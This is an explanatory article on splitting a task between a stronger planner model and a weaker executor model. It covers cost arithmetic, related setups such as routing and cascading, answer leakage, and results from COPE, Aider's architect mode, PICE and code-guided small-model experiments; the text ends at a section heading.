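# Splitting work between a stronger model that plans and a weaker model that executes

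## What a planner-executor split is

A planner-executor split divides one task between two language models. A stronger model, the planner, works out the structure of the solution and writes it down. A weaker model, the executor, follows that structure to produce the final output. The plan is whatever the planner hands over, such as a list of steps, an outline or a set of subtasks.

Take a bug report for a billing program: invoices exported for customers in California sometimes carry the next day's date. A strong model reads the report and the relevant code, and writes four steps:

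1. Find the function in the export module that writes the invoice date.
2. Convert the stored time, which is in UTC, to the customer's time zone before cutting it down to a date.
3. Add a test with a Los Angeles customer and an invoice issued at 02:00 UTC.
4. Run the export tests and repair anything the change broke.

A weaker model receives these steps along with the report, opens the files, edits the code and runs the tests. The strong model never touches the code. The harness is the software that gives the executor access to the files and returns the test results to it.

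*PEAR* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for attacks on planner-executor systems, illustrates the same two roles with a travel example. The planner extracts the dates, destination and budget from a request and proposes subtasks such as searching for flights, and the executor calls the tools that do the searching. The planner then looks at the outcome and can replan, so the process becomes a loop. Plans can also be much shorter. *Efficient LLM Collaboration via Planning* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) asks for a guideline of one or two sentences. A plan can also be a program that calls the executor (a scaffold). The strong model can stay involved after the start, either as an advisor, which gives guidance during the work without acting, or as an orchestrator, which keeps charge of the task and hands out subtasks. Some papers call the planner a generator, architect or decomposer,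 and the executor a solver, editor or worker.

*Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) points out that this arrangement can fail either because the plan suits the task badly or because the agent departs from a good plan. If step 2 above misdiagnosed the bug, an executor that followed the plan would break something else. If the executor skipped step 3, the fault would lie in uptake, meaning whether the executor acts on what it receives.

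### Why divide the work

The main reason to split the work is price. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists that model at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5* page lists the company's small model at $0.10 and $0.50 for prompts of up to 100,000 tokens, so Fable is 80 times as expensive. If the invoice repair takes 20,000 output tokens, they would cost 80 cents with Fable and one cent with Haiku. A 400-token plan written by Fable would add 1.6 cents to the Haiku price.

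That calculation overstates the savings from the split because it leaves out the cost of reading. An agent re-sends its instructions, tool definitions and history at every step, and Mane (2026), in *How to cut the cost of running AI agents*, cites telemetry in which input tokens account for about 85% of a typical session's cost. Even a short plan can therefore be expensive. If Fable reads 100,000 tokens of code before planning, that costs another 80 cents, as much as all the output it would have written. The split can still save money, since using a strong model alone would mean paying for its context again at each step (at a discount where the provider caches it). Willison (2026), who tracks model prices, adds that price per token is a poor guide to total cost because models can use very different numbers of tokens on the same problem. An executor with a low price per token may still be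 expensive to run if it struggles with the task.

Figures from the coding company Cursor show both effects. In *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, Wilson Lin describes teams of agents rebuilding the database SQLite from its manual. The executors used at least 69% of the tokens in every run and over 90% in most. Yet when Claude Opus 4.8 planned and Cursor's cheaper Composer 2.5 executed, the planner accounted for about two-thirds of the cost.

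Some executors also run on hardware the user already owns. In *Delegent*, Jimmy Lin (2026) hands subtasks to a two-billion-parameter model that fits on a laptop. Lee and colleagues likewise run their small models locally and count only the fees for the paid model, which understates the cost for anyone who doesn't already have the hardware.

By late 2026, the companies selling models were recommending the planner-executor split. Anthropic suggested having Fable or Opus plan the work and pass subtasks to Haiku. Google, in a passage Willison quotes, offered Gemini 4 Hydrogen as an "execution engine" for larger Gemini models. These are sales descriptions, but they show that the split had become an ordinary way to set up a product.

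### Routing, cascading, distillation and self-planning

Several other arrangements combine a strong and a weak model, and their savings are easy to mistake for those of a planner-executor split.

In routing, a separate component picks one model to handle each query. *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (Moslem and Kelleher, 2026) gives the example of RouteLLM, which estimates the probability that the strong model's answer would be better than the weak model's and chooses accordingly. A router would send the whole repair of the invoice bug to one model or the other. In cascading, the weak model tries first, and the strong model takes over if the estimated quality is too low. The strong model then works on the repair itself and doesn't write instructions for another model.

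The boundary between a planner-executor split and cascading is blurred in practice. COPE, a system built by Lee and colleagues, uses both. The small model first plans and solves the problem alone, typically eight times. If fewer than about three-quarters of its answers agree, the large model writes a guideline, which is added to the small model's prompt for another attempt. If fewer than half agree this time, the large model plans and solves the problem itself. Only the middle stage is a split, so COPE's overall savings come partly from easy problems that never reach the large model.

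Distillation trains the weak model on the strong model's output, after which the weak model works without help. In *Divide-or-Conquer?* (2024), for instance, Wu, Bai and colleagues collected subquestions that GPT-3.5-turbo had written and trained the smaller Vicuna-13B to produce similar ones. A split needs no training, but it requires a call to the strong model for every new task. Some methods fall between the two. The method in *Offline Guidance, Online Reasoning* (2026) stores a large model's guidance in an external bank, and a small model, with its weights unchanged, later draws on that guidance without calling the large one.

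Finally, a model can write its own plan before acting, which is called a self-plan, whereas an external plan comes from another model. Experiments need the self-plan as a control, because part of a split's benefit might come from having any plan at all. The size of that part seems to depend on the model. In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026), planning raised the success rate of the weaker model and mainly saved money on the stronger ones, while a model of intermediate strength, Nemotron-3 120B, showed no consistent gain. *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance* (2026) found that asking for a plan barely changed the accuracy of two GPT-5.6 models and Claude Opus 5 on three benchmarks, but imposed an overhead of 2.5 to 4 times for the GPT models and 9 to 15 times for Opus. The paper limits its conclusion to tasks that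 fit in the model's context window (the text it can take in at once), so the conclusion does not cover long agent work.

### Origins

The planner-executor split grew out of prompting techniques for a single model. Chain-of-thought prompting (2022) had a model write out its reasoning step by step before answering. Wu and colleagues recount that this often worked poorly on problems that went beyond the examples in the prompt, and that least-to-most prompting, from the same year, addressed this by having the model break a question into subquestions and answer them in sequence. Plan-and-solve prompting (2023) had the model plan the whole problem first and then carry out the plan. The next step was to divide planning and execution between different models. Arize's *How cheap models changed multi-agent economics* traces that step to HuggingGPT, which in March 2023 used a language model to direct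 a set of specialist models, and to Plan-and-Act, which formalized separate planner and executor models in 2025.

Wu and colleagues asked whether planning can be separated from solving. They argued that splitting "who is older, Messi or Ronaldo?" into two questions about ages and a comparison takes only reading comprehension, while answering it takes knowledge. They concluded that a small model can learn to break questions down, but a large model should still answer them. This is the reverse of the split described here. If most of a task's difficulty lies in carrying it out, the stronger model should be the executor.

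### Measuring what a split achieves

The experiments in later sections draw mostly on these tests:

- SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real bug reports and feature requests from open-source Python projects, and a model passes when its code change satisfies the project's tests.
- Terminal-Bench sets tasks that an agent must complete by typing commands on a computer, with automatic checks of the result.
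- τ²-bench puts an agent in a customer-service conversation where it must follow company policy while a simulated customer talks and sometimes acts too.
- ALFWorld is a text-based simulation of household chores, such as finding a mug, cleaning it and putting it away.
- Multiple-choice question sets, such as MMLU-Pro, pose exam questions with fixed options, so guessing alone earns some points.

A split's score means little without the scores of the two models working alone. Gap recovered puts all three into one number:

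gap recovered = (split − weak) / (strong − weak)

If the weak model solves 40% of the tasks, the strong model 80% and the split 60%, the plan has closed half the gap between the two models: (60 − 40) / (80 − 40) = 0.5. The figure is negative if the plan makes the weak model do worse, and above 1 if the split beats the strong model. When the two models score nearly the same, the figure is erratic, because a point or two of noise can move it from 0 to 1.

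Lee and colleagues tested this split on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. Llama-3.2-3B scored 42.8% alone, and GPT-4o-mini scored 73.8%. With plans from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.2-3B reached 53.0%, recovering 0.33 of the gap. The smaller Llama-3.2-1B gained slightly more points, rising from 25.2% to 36.4%, but recovered only 0.23 of its gap because it started further behind GPT-4o-mini. The fraction recovered also depends on the baseline. Llama-3.2-3B did worse with its own plans (37.6%) than with none, while GPT-4o-mini did better with its own (76.2%). Measured between those two self-plan scores, the same split recovers 0.40 of the gap.

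Using a strong model's plans often seems to close part of the performance gap between a weak model and a strong one. *Towards Feedback-to-Plan Decisions for Self-Evolving LLM Agents in CUDA Kernel Generation* (2026) compared three setups for writing graphics processor code: weak models using their own plans, the same models using a strong model's plans, and the strong models alone. The strong models' plans helped, but the weak models still generally performed worse than the strong ones.

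### Answer leakage

Gap recovered is the same number whether the plan transferred structure or just the answer. In answer leakage, the planner solves the problem and puts the solution in the plan, and the executor only copies it. For example, step 2 of the invoice plan could have contained the corrected line of code, and the tests would still have passed.

Leaked answers matter much more in some cases than in others. *GRASP* (2026), which presents a planning method of that name, counts a plan as leaking if the final answer appears anywhere in it. On ZebraLogic, a set of logic-grid puzzles, a version of the rival method PlanGEN produced 145 leaking plans, while GRASP produced 31. With those plans discounted, PlanGEN's accuracy fell to 27.1%, while GRASP's was 55.7%. *Reasoning that Travels* (2026) studied a related case, in which one model receives part of another's reasoning and must answer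 immediately. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, in 94.5% of the successful runs the paper analyzed, the receiving model first answered correctly at or after the point where the answer appeared in the reasoning. The link was weaker on ZebraLogic and MMLU-Pro, although on ZebraLogic an average of about 83% of the answer's components had appeared before the receiving models first succeeded. Reasoning traces are closer to worked solutions than most plans are, so these figures probably overstate the problem for a planner-executor split.

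*Think First, Diffuse Fast* (2026) found much less leakage. It gave a stronger model's plans to a diffusion language model, which refines a whole text in parallel, and tested it on GSM8K's grade-school word problems. When the plan contained no number matching the correct answer, the model still reached 80.1% accuracy, compared with 75.6% without plans. The paper attributes at most 1.4 points of the total 11.6-point gain to leakage. The 4.5-point difference is a rough guide because the problems with these plans may have been harder or easier than the rest.

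Searching for the answer also catches only the most obvious leaks. *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026) instead uses a language model as a judge, which flags a hint if it states the answer or an equivalent value and passes it if it offers only methods or a partial setup. But a partial setup can give away a lot. Lee and colleagues print a problem about sharing out gold coins, along with the planner's guideline for it, which is to find the smallest x for which the total, 7x + 53, is divisible by 8 and greater than 200. The answer, 203, doesn't appear in the guideline, so both the search and the judge would pass it, even though the planner has done most of the mathematics and left the executor only arithmetic. Leaks are even harder to define in code repair, where many different edits can fix the same bug and there is no single string to search for.

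## Plans written in ordinary language before the work starts

In the simplest planner-executor split, the planner writes a plan in ordinary language, passes it to the executor and takes no further part. The system's builder has to choose what the planner reads, what the plan should include and leave out, and what the executor receives.

For a maths problem, the planner usually needs only the problem. Lee and colleagues get their short guidelines by telling the planner to act as "a skilled math coach" and asking it for strategy and key ideas. They use a second prompt to get the goal in one sentence. Planners for software tend to write more. *Architect*, a prompt for software design, calls for specific, detailed steps that a junior engineer could carry out, but forbids code. *The Architect/Editor Split* (Bob, 2026) describes the same rule in the coding agent gptme, where the planner has no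 tools and must write only prose. Leaving out code keeps the plan short, which saves money when the planner's tokens cost more than the executor's, and stops the planner from doing the executor's job.

Lee and colleagues give the executor the original problem along with the plan. Sending only the plan would shorten the prompt, but the executor could not recover any facts the planner left out.

### A vague plan and a precise one

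Suppose the question is: "A clinic opened on Monday 3 March. It sees 12 patients each weekday and 5 each Saturday. It closes on Sundays, and it also closed on 18 and 21 April. How many patients had it seen by the end of 30 April?"

A vague plan might read:

1. Work out how many days the clinic was open.
2. Multiply by the number of patients.
3. Take account of any special cases.

A precise plan of the same length might read:

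1. Count the weekdays and the Saturdays from 3 March to 30 April separately, including both end dates.
2. Find out which days of the week 18 and 21 April were, and subtract each from the matching count.
3. Multiply the weekdays by 12 and the Saturdays by 5, then add the two results.

The right answer is 532. The period has 43 weekdays and 8 Saturdays, and both closures fell on weekdays, so the calculation is 41 × 12 + 8 × 5. An executor could follow every line of the vague plan and still get 588, because line 2 treats Saturdays like any other day and so multiplies all 49 open days by 12. A capable executor would get 532 anyway by using the two rates in the question, but without any help from the plan.

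The precise plan removes that mistake without stating the answer. The executor still has to do the counting and could easily miss a Saturday. It also needs the original question to tell which dates were Saturdays, because the plan doesn't mention that 3 March was a Monday. If the planner had written "up to but not including 30 April", an executor that followed the plan would have answered 520.

The same kinds of content turn up in most written plans, and each can go missing:

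| What a plan can carry | Example | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| The goal and its conditions | Count patients up to and including 30 April | The executor solves a slightly different problem |
| The method | Count weekdays and Saturdays separately | The executor falls back on its own method, which may be worse |
| The order of the steps | Subtract the closures before multiplying | The executor repeats or skips work |
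| Facts from the task | 3 March was a Monday | The executor guesses, unless it also has the task |
| Where to look | The invoice date comes from the export module | The executor spends tokens searching, or edits the wrong file |
| Reasons and rejected options | Leave the stored time in UTC, because other modules read it | The executor may "fix" something the planner left alone on purpose |
| A check on the result | Run the export tests | An error reaches the user |

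An executor may also miss part of a plan that exceeds its input limit. *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026) reports an example from image generation, in which a language model wrote plans for the image generator SDXL, whose text encoder takes in only 77 tokens. The median plan ran to 117 tokens, and 93% of the plans were over the limit, so the end of nearly every plan had no effect on the picture. The planner usually named the subject first, so the encoder received the name but not the elaboration. A 112-word plan therefore improved the score by only 0.18, barely more than a 19-word name (0.14) and less than a 41-word sentence that fitted within the limit (0.30). With an image model that could read the whole text, the full plan improved the score by 0.39 and the name by 0.18. Language models accept far longer inputs, so they will rarely cut off a plan this way.

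### COPE

COPE, a system by Lee and colleagues, combines a split between planning and execution with a cascade. In the first round the small model works alone, in the second it works with the large model's plan, and in the third the large model takes over.

Plans carry over from one round to the next. In round 1, the small model writes a separate plan for each of its eight attempts, and COPE returns the most common answer if enough attempts agree. If they don't, COPE keeps one of the plans that led to that answer. In round 2, the small model makes eight more attempts with both this plan and one written by the large model in its prompt. In round 3, the large model solves the problem once, using the plan it wrote earlier.

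In an example from Lee and colleagues, the task is to count the ways six cars can line up at a three-lane junction so that every lane is occupied. On its own, the small model EXAONE-3.5-2.4B treated one lane as empty and answered 729. For its second attempt, it had its own goal sentence, that each lane must hold at least one car, and a guideline from GPT-4o-mini to count all the arrangements, subtract those with an empty lane and add back those with two empty lanes. Following this plan, the small model calculated 729 − 192 + 3 = 540, which is correct.

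The tests covered MATH-500, the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME competition, and MBPP, a set of 500 short Python exercises. The small model was EXAONE-3.5-2.4B, except on AIME, where it was Qwen-2.5-3B. Costs are API fees per million problems.

| Test and large model | Small model, one try | Small model, several tries | Large model alone | COPE | Cost, large model alone | Cost, COPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
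| MATH-500, GPT-4o | 52.8% | 65.2% | 75.2% | 75.8% | $5,025 | $2,766 |
| MATH-500, GPT-4o-mini | 52.8% | 65.2% | 73.8% | 74.4% | $355 | $212 |
| AIME 2024, Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.3% | 6.7% | 33.3% | 40.0% | $502 | $478 |
| MBPP, GPT-4o | 42.2% | 57.2% | 64.0% | 66.4% | $4,889 | $1,279 |
| MBPP, GPT-4o-mini | 42.2% | 57.2% | 57.6% | 62.2% | $276 | $77 |

COPE cuts costs by between 40% and 74% on MATH-500 and MBPP, but the evidence that it improves accuracy is weaker. Its lead over the large model on MATH-500 is 0.6 points, which is smaller than the standard deviations of 0.8 to 0.9 points over five repeated runs. On AIME, it leads by two problems out of 30, and the cost hardly falls, presumably because the small model could settle so few of the problems. On MBPP, COPE had the advantage of running each program against the tests supplied with the exercise and accepting one that passed, whereas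 the large model wrote one program and submitted it. A separate hidden set of tests determined the score.

Voting over repeated attempts alone raised the small model from 52.8% to 65.2% on MATH-500, so most of its improvement needed no help from a larger model. Lee and colleagues also ran COPE with GPT-4o-mini and stopped it after round 2, so that the large model wrote plans but never solved a problem. That version scored 71.8% and cost $50 per million problems, a seventh of the price of GPT-4o-mini alone. Measured from 65.2%, it recovered 0.77 of the gap. Some of the 6.6-point gain over voting must come from the small model's own plans and its second batch of attempts, so 0.77 is an upper estimate of how much the large model's plans contributed.

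In the full version of that test, round 1 settled 204 of the 500 problems, round 2 settled 150, and the remaining 146 went to round 3, which accounted for about three-quarters of the cost. With either large model, COPE did better than a plain cascade, in which the large model takes over without a planning round in between. With GPT-4o, the cascade's better variant reached 73.0% at $3,021, while COPE reached 75.8% at $2,766. The comparison is imperfect because only the cascade's prompts contained worked examples.

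The averages also hide a drop in accuracy on the hardest of MATH-500's five difficulty levels, where COPE with GPT-4o-mini solved 49.3% of the problems and GPT-4o-mini alone solved 54.5%. Even when eight samples from the small model reached a consensus, the answer was correct only 84.1% of the time. In the other cases, COPE returned a wrong answer to a problem that the large model might have solved.

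Lee and colleagues also varied the planner. Llama-3.2-1B gained 11 points on MATH-500 with plans from GPT-4o-mini, but less than one point with plans from Llama-3.2-3B. Plans from Llama-3.2-1B lowered GPT-4o-mini's score from 73.8% to 69.6%. The form of the plan mattered too. Llama-3.2-1B scored 25.2% with no plan, 30.2% when it wrote itself a one-sentence goal, and 23.2% when it wrote itself guidelines.

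### One model to describe a code change, another to write it

Paul Gauthier's coding assistant Aider has an architect mode, in which one model (the architect) describes how to change the code and another (the editor) turns that description into edits that the software can apply. According to Aidermacs, an Emacs interface for Aider that links to Aider's announcement of 26 September 2024, the mode had produced the best results to that date on Aider's code-editing benchmark.

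In a common format for code edits, the model quotes the lines to be replaced and then gives the new ones. The quoted lines must match the file exactly, including the indentation, or the software can't apply the edit. A model can therefore find the right fix for a bug and still fail the test because it misquoted the file. Bob argues that strong reasoning models are particularly prone to this error, and that lighter models tuned for editing code make it less often.

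Tests on Aider support the idea that a demanding format can hurt the code inside it. In *LLMs are bad at returning code in JSON*, Willison (2024) reports an experiment in which Gauthier had models return the same kind of code either in Markdown, which is close to plain text, or inside JSON, a strict data format. Averaged over five runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's pass rate was 60.5% with Markdown and 54.1% with JSON. DeepSeek-Coder V2 dropped from 60.6% to 51.1%. The May 2024 version of GPT-4o barely changed, at 60.0% and 59.6%. How much a strict format hurts therefore varies widely between models, and a planner that handles formats well benefits less from an editor.

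Architect mode can score higher because the editor correctly formats a change that the architect had right but failed to format. In that case, the plan may not have given the editor anything it couldn't have worked out itself. PromptLayer's *Aider architect mode* relays Aider's observation that the mode can help even when the same model fills both roles. There is no stronger planner then, so the benefit has to come from doing the thinking and the formatting in separate steps.

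By early 2025, pairs of models were among the leaders on Aider's newer benchmark, Aider Polyglot. It has 225 exercises, and a model that fails the tests sees the errors and gets a second attempt (Epoch AI, *Aider Polyglot*). DeepSeek R1 as architect with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as editor completed 64.0% for $13.29 (Willison, 2025, *Aider Polyglot leaderboard results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet*). Claude 3.7 Sonnet, working alone with a large thinking budget, completed 64.9% for $36.83. The pair was two exercises behind at little more than a third of the price. This comparison shows that the pair was good value, but not how much the plan added, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet was neither the architect nor the editor. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was also not a weak executor.

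Single models have long since outscored that pair. Steel.dev's leaderboard lists GPT-5 at high reasoning effort at 88.0% by itself. The mode has survived as a way to save money. gptme added its own version in May 2026, with a model such as Claude Opus 4.7 as architect and Claude Haiku 4.5 as editor. Bob puts the saving on complex changes at 5 to 10 times, but without benchmark results to support the figure. By default, gptme also shows the user the plan before the editor starts, and a bad idea is easier to spot in a paragraph of prose than in a long list of edits.

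### Outlines for prose

For writing, the natural plan is an outline. *PICE* (Zhan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with two sizes of model. A large model on a server, such as Qwen2.5-72B or Llama3-70B, sketches the answer in short, ungrammatical sentences. Small models on cheaper devices then expand the sketch. Each receives the question, the whole sketch and one sentence to expand, so several can work at once. If the large model predicts that the answer will be short, it skips the sketch and answers directly.

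The design is based on the idea that models of different sizes differ mainly in their predictions of the words that carry the meaning. Zhan and colleagues compared the probabilities that three Qwen2.5 models gave to the words of an answer and found the largest differences at words like "exist" and "simultaneously". When the models were given those key words, their probabilities for the rest were largely similar, especially for words like "to" and "of". A sketch of key words should therefore bring a small model's answer much closer to the large model's.

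The arrangement made the server more productive. With Llama3-70B, the number of questions answered per minute rose from 16.3 to 26.0, and the average wait fell from 122 seconds to 75. To measure quality, Zhan and colleagues had GPT-3.5 Turbo score the answers out of 10:

| Type of question | Small models alone | Large model alone | PICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 7.38 | 8.03 | 8.37 |
| Writing | 7.75 | 7.81 | 8.12 |
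| Humanities | 8.00 | 7.83 | 8.50 |
| Knowledge | 7.60 | 8.20 | 8.60 |
| Maths | 7.70 | 8.50 | 8.10 |
| Coding | 7.27 | 8.00 | 7.00 |

PICE did best on what a text covers and in what order, both of which an outline settles. The judge also ranked four systems' answers from 1 (best) to 4, and PICE averaged 1.10 for relevance and 1.13 for coherence, compared with 1.67 and 1.55 for the large model alone. On maths, where one wrong detail can spoil the answer, PICE closed only half of the gap between the small models and the large one. On coding it did worse than the small models with no sketch at all. Zhan and colleagues blame sketches that missed the essentials. Expanding the sentences in parallel probably made things worse, since a model writing the fourth step of a calculation doesn't have the result of the third, which another model is still working out.

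The scores above the large model's own are somewhat suspect. PICE generates several expansions and chooses among them with a formula that favours longer text, and language-model judges also tend to favour longer answers. The comparison didn't include small models expanding their own sketches, so it can't separate the value of the large model's sketch from the value of having any sketch. The higher marks on knowledge questions are also little evidence of factual accuracy, because they are the overall impressions of a judge model that was fairly weak by then.

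Other research on outlines has mostly studied a single model that writes both the outline and the text. This research gives some reason to doubt that a better outline always means a better text. Song (2026), in *A Multi-Framework Comparison of Outline Stages in Long-Form Generation with LLMs*, ran seven writing methods on one DeepSeek model and scored the outlines and the finished texts separately. The two rankings agreed only moderately, but this result is tentative because Song scored few finished texts and used the same model as writer and judge.

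Length is another difficulty. *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability* (2026) trained a model to turn a prompt into a detailed outline and the outline into chapters. The model learned to plan, but its later stages followed the prompt and the outline less and less. An outline for a long text may therefore need to be repeated or checked during the writing. In story-writing tests, *ConWriter* (2026) found that planning and memory aids helped models whose unaided stories tended to drift, but could hinder stronger ones. This is mildly encouraging for splitting the work, since the weaker model does the writing.

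Headings alone don't give the writer facts it lacks. A heading such as "Causes of the 2008 crisis" ensures that a report covers the causes, but a small model may still get them wrong. One remedy is to include in the outline how to find the evidence. In *RH-RAG* (2026), a system for writing long documents from a private collection, the planner reads summaries of the collection, chooses the sections and attaches a search query to each one. The writer uses that query to fetch relevant passages before drafting the section.

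## Plans written as programs that call the weaker model

A weaker model that receives a plan in prose has to keep track of the steps itself, and it may skip one or get the arithmetic wrong. When the plan is a program, the program runs the steps in order and does the calculations, and the weaker model only answers the prompts the program sends it.

*Self-Steering Language Models* (2025) describes DisCIPL, a system whose planner writes a program for each task. The program can have a small model write text or estimate how probable a given text is. If the program fails, the planner receives the error and tries again. According to *Enabling small language models to solve complex reasoning tasks*, an article from MIT's computer science department, DisCIPL's reasoning was 40.1% shorter than that of OpenAI's o1, and the system cost 80.2% less. Code is more compact than reasoning in prose, and the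 small Llama models used as executors cost 1,000 to 10,000 times less per token than comparable reasoning models.

In *Code-Guided Reasoning for Small Language Models*, Biswas, Patel and colleagues (2026) measured how much such programs improve a small model's answers. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write a separate Python program for each of 3,569 multiple-choice questions from nine sets, including MMLU-Pro, AIME, MedQA (medical board questions) and OpenBookQA (elementary science). Six small models served as executors, which gave 20,498 results to score.

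### One question, step by step

One OpenBookQA question asks where fog is most likely: a marsh (A), a tundra (B), the plains (C) or a desert (D). Opus's program starts from some background, namely that fog forms when air near the ground cools to its dew point. It compares the four places by moisture, cooling, wind and how far the air is from its dew point. Then it calls the executor. In outline, the rest of the program looks like this:

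```
first  = letter(ask(analysis))
second = letter(ask(verification))
if first == second:
    assisted = first
else:
    assisted = letter(ask(tiebreaker))
generator_side = "A"
```

Here `ask` sends a prompt to the executor, and `letter` picks out the first standalone capital letter in the reply. Asked the question directly, Granite 4H Small answered E, which wasn't one of the options. With the program, it gave the correct answer, A.

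Biswas and colleagues score three answers to every question:

- The direct answer is what the executor gives when it sees only the question and its options and must reply with a single letter.
- The assisted answer is the letter that the program selects from the executor's replies.
- The generator-side answer is the planner's own choice, which it writes into the program. (Biswas and colleagues call the planner the generator.) The last line of the outline records it, and the program doesn't pass that line on to the executor.

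### The scores

The main comparison covers the 34 pairings of executor and question set in which the executor got at least one direct answer right. On average, direct accuracy was 38.11%, assisted accuracy was 66.21% and generator-side accuracy was 81.58%. If generator-side accuracy is treated as the strong model's accuracy when working alone, the programs closed 64.7% of the gap between the executors and the strong model.

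| Results included | Direct | Assisted | Generator-side | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 20,498 results | 23.27% | 62.41% | 79.19% | 0.70 |
| 34 combinations with some correct direct answers | 38.11% | 66.21% | 81.58% | 0.65 |
| 19 combinations with direct accuracy above 30% | 59.59% | 73.69% | 82.6% | 0.61 |
| 20 combinations with no correct direct answers | 0% | 62.19% | 82.30% | 0.76 |

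In the last row, Llama 3.2 11B got none of the 500 OpenBookQA questions right on the direct test. Guessing among the four options would have got about 125, so the zero must come from a fault in the test, not from what the model knows about science. Nearly all the direct replies contained a letter, but it probably often wasn't one of the options, as with Granite's E. The rule for finding letters doesn't check them against the options, so a reply that began "I think the answer is A" would count as I.

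Biswas and colleagues exclude these zero scores from their main comparison for that reason, but they include any combination with at least one correct answer. Llama 3.2 11B alone answered only six of 499 MedQA questions correctly, again far fewer than guessing would get. With the programs it reached 84.57%, a gain of 83 points, which is the largest in the main comparison.

The 19 combinations with direct accuracy above 30% give a fairer picture, with an average gain of 14.11 points, half the headline figure. Some gains were still large. Gemma 4 E2B rose from 52.91% to 91.58% on MedQA, and Nemotron-3-Nano-4B rose from 64.13% to 86.77% on MMLU-Pro. But these two executors account for 17 of the 19 combinations, so there is little evidence about how other capable small models would do.

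The averages for each executor also suggest that the direct test understated some models badly:

| Executor | Direct | Assisted |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B | 65.62% | 79.47% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 55.32% | 70.74% |
| Granite 8B Code | 20.53% | 52.53% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 1.66% | 69.64% |
| Granite 4H Small | 0.53% | 45.77% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 0.29% | 70.19% |

Gemma and Llama scored 55 points apart when they answered directly and less than one point apart with the programs. Either Llama had much more knowledge than its direct score suggested, or the programs supplied most of what both models needed.

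### How much of the answer came from the planner

In some cases, the programs clearly did supply the answer. One of the AIME problems is to count the ways 8 of 16 chairs can be occupied with no three occupied chairs in a row, and give the remainder when that count is divided by 1,000. The program counts the arrangements and puts both the count and the remainder in the prompt. The count is 2,907, so the executor only has to find the option 907. This is answer leakage, even though the program calculated the number and the planner never wrote it down.

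Mistral Small 3.1 24B rose from 3.33% to 83.33% on AIME. If many of the other 29 programs work like this one, the model's score is almost no evidence of whether it can do competition mathematics with a good plan.

Questions without numbers can leak too. In one MedQA example, an older patient has stomach trouble, disturbed vision, a slow pulse and high potassium. The program's first prompt covers the symptoms in general, but the next one has the executor test the hypothesis of digoxin poisoning, so the planner has already done most of the diagnosis. Prompts like this fit the planner's instructions, which warned that the executor might lack knowledge of the subject and that extra context could help.

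The instructions also prohibited hard-coded answers, but nothing enforced this. Biswas and colleagues searched the programs for lines that set the assisted answer to a fixed letter, and found them in 43 of the 3,569 files. Removing those results left the average gain almost unchanged, at 28.11 points, so blatant hard-coding doesn't explain the improvement. The search would have missed the chairs program, though, because the executor does choose the letter in that program.

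The planner's influence shows more clearly in the cases where it was wrong. The generator-side answer was wrong in about 4,270 of the 20,498 results, and the assisted answer was right in only 249 of those, or 6%. When the generator-side answer was right, the assisted answer was right 77% of the time. The 6% rate is well below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Harder questions, longer lists of options and mistakes in the answer keys could all lower it, but it is roughly what one would expect if the executors mostly gave the answers the prompts steered them toward.

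A pilot on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, suggests the same thing. Nemotron's score rose from 12.57% to 34.03%, exactly the generator-side score.

### Extra calls and missing controls

The assisted runs also had much more computing to work with. They used 148 million executor tokens, about 7.4 times the direct runs' 20 million, and averaged seven calls per question instead of one. The planner's instructions set a limit of ten calls, but the software didn't enforce it, and one result took 90. The software could also rerun the program if no valid letter came back.

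Extra attempts can help without any plan, as voting did for Lee and colleagues' small model on MATH-500. Biswas and colleagues name four comparisons that they didn't run:

- The executor could answer directly several times and vote, using as many tokens as the assisted runs.
- It could reason step by step before answering, which the direct prompt didn't ask for.
- It could receive several prompts in a fixed sequence with no program behind them.
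- The planner could answer the questions directly.

Without the first three, no one can tell how much of the gain came from the programs. Even for capable executors, some of the 14.11 points may come from the chance to reason and try again.

The fourth matters most for anyone thinking of using the method. Opus had already committed to the generator-side answers before the program ran, and in the main comparison they were about 15 points more accurate than the assisted ones. Answering with one letter would also have taken Opus far fewer tokens than writing a program. Biswas and colleagues have no records of what the planner's calls cost, but for single multiple-choice questions, asking Opus directly would very likely have been cheaper and more accurate. They present the method as a way of measuring small models and don't claim that it saves money.

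### Questions on which the programs did harm

All the losses in the main comparison were on Time-MQA, a set of questions about series of measurements over time. One question is about a short sequence that falls to a minimum and then rises. The program for it summarizes the trend, has the executor classify the pattern in several ways and takes a vote.

| Executor | Generator-side | Direct | Assisted | Change in points |
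|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 11B | 61.54% | 1.42% | 56.68% | +55.3 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 60.64% | 8.23% | 49.40% | +41.2 |
| Granite 4H Small | 59.37% | 3.58% | 21.89% | +18.3 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B | 62.05% | 62.25% | 61.04% | −1.2 |
| Granite 8B Code | 59.51% | 31.70% | 29.24% | −2.5 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 61.45% | 61.65% | 56.22% | −5.4 |

The three executors with very low direct scores gained accuracy, and the three more capable ones lost some. Gemma's and Nemotron's direct answers were already as accurate as the planner's, which explains why the planner's programs didn't help them. It doesn't explain why Gemma lost more than five points, or why Granite 8B Code, which was 28 points behind the planner, still did slightly worse with the programs.

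Biswas and colleagues suggest that splitting a question the executor can already handle may introduce inconsistencies or distract it from the relevant part of the series, though they say this is unproven. Some losses may also come from failures to extract the answer letter. Across all the question sets, the extraction rule found no letter in 15.67% of assisted answers, compared with 0.44% of direct ones. The smaller losses may not be real, since Nemotron's is only six questions out of 498 and there was only one result per question.

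### One program for thousands of questions

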